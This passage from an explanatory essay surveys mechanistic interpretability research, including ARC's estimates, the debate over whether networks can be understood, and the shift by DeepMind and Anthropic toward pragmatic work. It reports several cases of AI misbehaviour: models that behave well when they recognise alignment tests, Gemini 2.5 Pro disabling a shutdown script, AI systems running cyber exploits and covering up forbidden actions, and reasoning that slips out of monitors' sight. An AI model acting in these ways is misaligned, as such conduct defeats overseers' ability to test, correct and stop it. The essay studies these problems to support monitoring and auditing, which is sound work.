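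These five neurons are good candidates for atoms of computation, because each has a short formula and they combine through simple weights. But most of the other eleven have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to the neurons in its hand-built version. The formulas are also approximate, and the errors matter more in neurons that depend on several others. ARC therefore could not turn its partial understanding into a competitive estimate of the accuracy, and said doing so would be a major research breakthrough.

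Readers who took up the challenge got further with the other neurons. One found that removing almost any neuron hurt accuracy badly, and that the network seemed to encode its answer in two ways, depending on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. These findings came largely from watching the network run, but a mechanistic estimate has to derive them from the weights. In an August 2026 talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still said that matching sampling "can be surprisingly difficult to achieve".

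ARC wants to replace this kind of analysis with an algorithm that produces the estimates itself. Such an algorithm could exploit all the structure in a network without anyone being able to understand it. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

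## Can people understand the parts and how they combine?

ARC is prepared to accept an account of a network that only an algorithm can use. The circuits programme was meant to produce one that people can understand. People could fail to understand a network even if it consisted entirely of real, simple parts. They might lack a concept for what a part does, there might be too many parts, or nobody might be able to summarise how the parts interact.

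A missing concept is the easiest of these obstacles to overcome. People had no name for what InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors respond to, but a sentence and a few pictures are enough to teach the idea. A concept that rests on hundreds of other unfamiliar concepts would be much harder to teach.

The number of parts is already a problem. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. A researcher who read one feature description a minute, for 40 hours a week and 50 weeks a year, would need 250 years to read all of them.

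Interactions between parts can be a bigger problem than the number of parts. Suppose 30 parts are each either on or off. If each adds a fixed amount to the output, 30 numbers describe their combined effect. If each pair also has its own effect, the description needs another 435 numbers. If every combination has an unrelated effect, it needs $2^{30}$ numbers, or about a billion, even though each part is simple by itself. More people can help work through a long list of parts, but they can't shorten this description, because its entries are unrelated.

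### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Many interpretability researchers assume that networks will not present these obstacles in their worst form. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) stated this assumption as a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It holds that people can understand the algorithms that neural networks learn when they generalise, that is, when they use regularities in their training data to handle new inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if the conjecture is true.

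On one view, a network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, in the steps that lead from input to output. A researcher's explanation is explanatorily faithful if it matches both those steps and the final answer. At every layer $i$, the explanation's intermediate results $s_i$ should be close to the network's activations $x_i$ across the whole range of inputs under study. This is stricter than the faithfulness score for the Mary and John circuit, which compared only outputs.

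Faithfulness in this sense doesn't guarantee understanding, because a complete copy of the network would match every activation without explaining anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore tie understanding to compression. Someone who understands a pendulum can replace a long record of its positions with one equation and the pendulum's starting conditions. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is also compressed and is no easier to read than the original. A useful explanation has to be both short and possible for a person to follow, and the definition of faithfulness doesn't ensure that a network has one.

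The programme depends on some version of the conjecture. If people are to understand a network's own algorithm, it has to be one they can understand. That is nearly true by definition, so the important question is how strong a version the programme needs. One person doesn't have to understand a whole network. No engineer knows every line of a large operating system, but someone can usually explain any given line. Nor does every mechanism have to be understandable. A researcher who wants to know why a model deceives its users can ignore how it conjugates French verbs.

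The restriction to algorithms that generalise is harder to apply. Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude memorised answers and "bags of faulty heuristics". But the overlapping rules of thumb that language models use for arithmetic fall somewhere in between, since they get many sums right without amounting to a tidy algorithm. If defenders of the conjecture could dismiss every messy mechanism as a failure to generalise, no evidence would count against it. They would need to test how well the network generalises to new inputs before anyone tried to interpret the network.

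By that measure, the AlgZoo network with 432 parameters generalises well, but ARC still can't fully explain it. This suggests that the difficulty grows quickly, but it doesn't refute the conjecture, because the researchers may not have found the explanation yet.

### Structure above the level of circuits

In his 2023 essay "Interpretability Dreams", Chris Olah wrote that features and circuits give a microscopic view of a network, while most of the questions people care about are macroscopic. He hoped that larger-scale structure would connect the two levels, much as cells form tissues and organs. A person could then learn a modest number of large structures and look at the small parts only when necessary.

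There are some modest precedents, such as InceptionV1's family of curve detectors and the similar layering of neurons in separate copies of GPT-2. These regularities make a network easier to describe, but they are still far from equivalent to the organs of a body.

A large structure is useful only if people can reason about it without going back to its parts. Let $x$ be the activations of all the small parts, $F$ the computation that the network performs on them next, and $\pi$ a rule that summarises many activations in a few numbers. The summary is good enough if there is a simple function $G$ for which

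$$\pi(F(x)) \approx G(\pi(x)).$$

A summary of one layer has to be enough to predict the summary of a later layer. Suppose someone summarises two detectors' activations, $a$ and $b$, by their sum. This works if the next layer uses only $a + b$, but fails if that layer uses the product $ab$, because the pairs (2, 2) and (1, 3) have the same sum but different products.

The groups of features in attribution graphs, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", roughly satisfy the condition on the prompts tested. Nobody has shown that a language model has large structures that satisfy it across most of the model's behaviour.

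### The argument from complexity

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued the opposite in a 2025 article, "The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability". They wrote that large networks are complex systems, like weather or brains, and that people can't usefully explain their behaviour by breaking it down into small mechanisms. They doubted that anyone could compress a model with a terabyte of weights into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They recommended working from the top down instead, by finding and controlling high-level patterns in a model's activations, much as meteorologists study fronts and storms without tracking individual molecules.

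A long book takes up about a megabyte as plain text, so a terabyte corresponds to a million long books. But a network's size alone doesn't show whether people can understand it, because some of what it stores is information rather than procedure. An encyclopaedia is also too long to remember, but people can still understand it because the entries are separate and a reader can look up the relevant one. Elhage and colleagues made a similar comparison for their one-layer attention model. The complexity argument is much stronger for behaviour in which many parts interact, such as a long chain of reasoning.

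Networks are also easier to study than weather or brains. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers can measure every activation exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene wherever they like. They concede that this access has not been enough to make networks understandable. But it does let researchers test proposed summaries with much less effort than other scientists need, and it makes past failures to understand other complex systems an imperfect guide to whether networks can be understood.

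Hendrycks and Hiscott's alternative is compatible with much of the circuits programme. High-level patterns in activations might be the larger-scale structures that Olah hoped for, found by working from the top down rather than up from circuits. The two sides disagree about whether researchers will ever connect those patterns to circuits, and whether they need to.

### Google DeepMind turns to practical tasks

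In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (1 December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained why the Google DeepMind team had moved away from complete reverse engineering. They were disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including their own. They wanted research that would be useful within about ten years, and preferably within the two to five years in which they thought artificial general intelligence might arrive. Models had also begun to behave in ways worth studying directly, such as disabling a mechanism for shutting them down.

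Some of their reasons are technical. Features may be spread across several layers, and dictionaries leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. When researchers remove a component, others can compensate, as the backup heads did in GPT-2, which makes the result hard to interpret. Models now write long chains of reasoning and use external tools, so explaining one behaviour may mean explaining thousands of predictions, each depending on the words sampled before it. Models designed to be interpretable avoid some of these problems, but the team saw no sign that they would become cheap enough for leading AI systems.

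The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems on current models that stand in for a problem expected in future ones. Its favourite example comes from Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model misbehaved in 0% of its existing alignment tests. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Lindsey's group took the difference between the activations on two contrasting prompts, which gave a direction $v$ associated with being tested, and subtracted a multiple of it while the model ran:

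$$h' = h - \lambda v.$$

The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. This gave the auditors a more realistic picture, although nobody knew how the model recognised a test or how that changed its behaviour. Sparse autoencoders, which had taken years of research, produced directions that did no better than this one pair of prompts.

In another case, the DeepMind team investigated a model's behaviour by reading its written reasoning, without looking inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. Its reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether the problems or the shutdown took priority. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

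These cases show that partial understanding can be useful, but they don't show that full understanding is impossible. Nanda, Engels and colleagues write that they "can't rule out" success for more ambitious goals and that reverse engineering should continue as one bet among several. But they want to judge it by its results on tasks rather than by how accurately it reconstructs activations. Their own work on sparse autoencoders in 2024 had pursued better reconstruction, and in hindsight they thought it had taught them little about whether the method worked. Robert Wiblin described the change more starkly in his introduction to an interview with Nanda for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, writing that the most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

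Readers disagreed about what the announcement meant. One, who had been sceptical of mechanistic interpretability for years, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and linked to Hendrycks and Hiscott's article. Another worried that researchers who must justify their work by its expected impact will miss the most important discoveries. This reader argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. A third replied that most progress comes from modest, incremental work.

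A forum post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, warns that interpretability methods take more resources than prompting a model, but researchers judge both by the same scores. As a result, it argues, the projects that continue will be those that beat the simpler methods, whether or not they help anyone understand the network. This is a real risk, but proxy tasks can also test understanding. In one task that the DeepMind team recommends, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model, and others try to discover it without being told what it is.

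### The case for staying ambitious

Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led the work on weight-sparse transformers, replied within days in "An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability". He defended the aim of fully understanding how networks work and thought others had been too quick to declare it dead. When two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as a model cooperating honestly or only pretending to, understanding the mechanism may be the only way to tell which is right. Gao compared this with giving programmers a debugger instead of leaving them to print out values and guess. He also expected a deep understanding of current models to carry over to future ones better than techniques tuned to today's problems.

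As evidence of progress, Gao pointed to circuits that had become simpler and passed stricter tests, including those in his team's sparse models. The circuit that closes a quotation mark supports this, but it doesn't resolve the DeepMind team's point about how much effort the work takes. Gao and the DeepMind team agree on most of the facts, and differ mainly in how long they are willing to wait and how valuable they think a complete explanation would be.

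Other researchers have kept the ambitious aim. In October 2026, Cammarata argued, based on his work on neurons, that the outlook was much better than he had feared. A November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues lists ambitious and pragmatic interpretability as two of six current approaches to the field.

### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had been the main group working on the circuits programme since 2021. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team's focus had shifted substantially over the past year. Its primary aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now favours research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new work that describes what models do at other levels of abstraction.

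Developers may be losing an easy way to monitor their models. They can often detect a problem by reading a model's written reasoning, but newer models do more of their work without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it more urgent to develop monitors that inspect activations directly.

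Another reason is to investigate misconduct that has already happened. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Interpretability tools can help investigators find out what led a model to act as it did. The team also continues its basic research on how models think and generalise.

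These are reasons to work on something else first, and they don't show that networks lack simple parts. A team that was certain such parts existed, but expected to need ten years to find them, would still change course if it needed better monitors within one year. The DeepMind announcement contains more evidence about the parts themselves, including the errors that dictionaries leave and the ability of networks to repair themselves, but this evidence concerns particular methods. It does make the ambitious aim look harder to achieve, and two of the leading teams pursuing it have given it a lower priority, which suggests that many experienced researchers do not expect it to produce results soon.

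A recent Anthropic tool shows what a different level of description can look like. The Jacobian lens translates a model's activations at an intermediate layer into a list of words that indicate the concepts represented there. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each number in a later result would change if each number in the activation changed slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text and uses the average as a fixed translation:

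$$\text{readout} = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} J_n\Big)\,h.$$

Some positions give very noisy tables, which distort the average. In *Circuits Updates* (October 2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey reported early results from an improved lens. It sorts the activations into clusters, fits a table to each cluster and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, the weights mostly discard the bad clusters. On the researchers' tests, the new lens revealed the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning more reliably.

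Suppose a model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A lens of this kind might show "Texas" in the middle layers. An investigator would then know that the model had identified the state, but not how the weights turned "Dallas" into "Texas". The first fact may be enough for many investigations, and a person can read it in a second.

### AI systems as interpreters

AI systems can take over much of the labour that makes a large number of parts unmanageable. OpenAI's 2023 project on neurons established a basic procedure:

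1. A language model reads passages marked with a neuron's activations and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
2. A language model that sees only the explanation predicts the neuron's activations on other text.
3. The explanation's score measures how closely the predictions match the real activations.

OpenAI applied this method to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, but only a little over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8 out of 1. By 2026, automatic descriptions had become good enough to use in experiments, as the simulation test by Tigges and colleagues showed. Cammarata now envisages running experiments on networks "at agentic scale", with AI agents proposing and testing explanations of neurons and circuits.

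Most of this work still describes parts one at a time. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, had a model describe a whole activation vector in ordinary sentences. They began with two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn an activation into text, and the other learns to turn the text back into an activation:

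$$h \;\longrightarrow\; \text{explanation} \;\longrightarrow\; \hat{h}.$$

Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make $\hat{h}$ as close to $h$ as possible. An explanation that omits something important makes the activation harder to rebuild, so training favours informative text. On a range of tests with three Claude models, the explanations became more informative as training went on.

Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The explanations suggested that the model sometimes represented a situation as a test without saying so, and the researchers checked these findings with other methods. AI agents also did better with these explanations than without them on a benchmark where they had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the explanations sometimes succeeded even without access to the data that had made the model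 misbehave.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the sentences are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that nothing in the training explicitly rewards explanations for being readable or faithful. The two copies could, in principle, come to use the word "blue" as a signal that the model is being tested. The second copy would rebuild the activation perfectly, but a human reader would be misled. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the describing model may invent thoughts the original never had, and that no one can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the text. The independent checks in the audit partly address this, but investigators would need to repeat them for each important finding.

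An explanation should also contain more than an observer could learn from the text the model was reading. The LessWrong writer testingthewaters suggests testing whether an explanation predicts a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Some of the evidence for natural language autoencoders would not easily pass this test. The autoencoders can reveal a user's occupation, but only where the context already implies it. Finding that a model is aware of being tested but doesn't say so is more informative, because the prompt alone can't establish this. testingthewaters would also like to see interpretability methods tested on gibberish, malicious prompts and newly invented patterns, because plausible guesses are most likely to be right on familiar text.

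### Explanations that no person can survey

An AI system might eventually write millions of pages that correctly explain a network. Mathematicians faced a similar problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a computer that checked nearly 2,000 cases. Nobody could check every case by hand, but mathematicians could examine the method and write independent programs to repeat the calculation, and most came to accept the result.

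People could check a vast explanation of a network in a similar way, without reading it all. They could ask an AI system to use the explanation to predict what will happen if they change a particular weight, then change the weight and see whether the prediction was right. They could also ask about one behaviour at a time and read only the relevant pages. If those pages made sense and the predictions kept coming true, they would have good reason to rely on the explanation in similar cases. But successful predictions on familiar inputs are weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones, and the AI system could be mistaken or misleading. A formal proof would remove some of that doubt, though researchers can so far produce one only for small networks.

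ARC would count such an explanation as a success if it gave accurate estimates of the network's behaviour. The explanation would only partly meet the original aim of *Zoom In*, because people would understand the pieces they had looked up and take the rest on trust. That may be acceptable for correcting a factual error in a chatbot. It is much riskier for finding out whether powerful AI systems are deceiving people, because the interpreter may be a copy of the system under suspicion.
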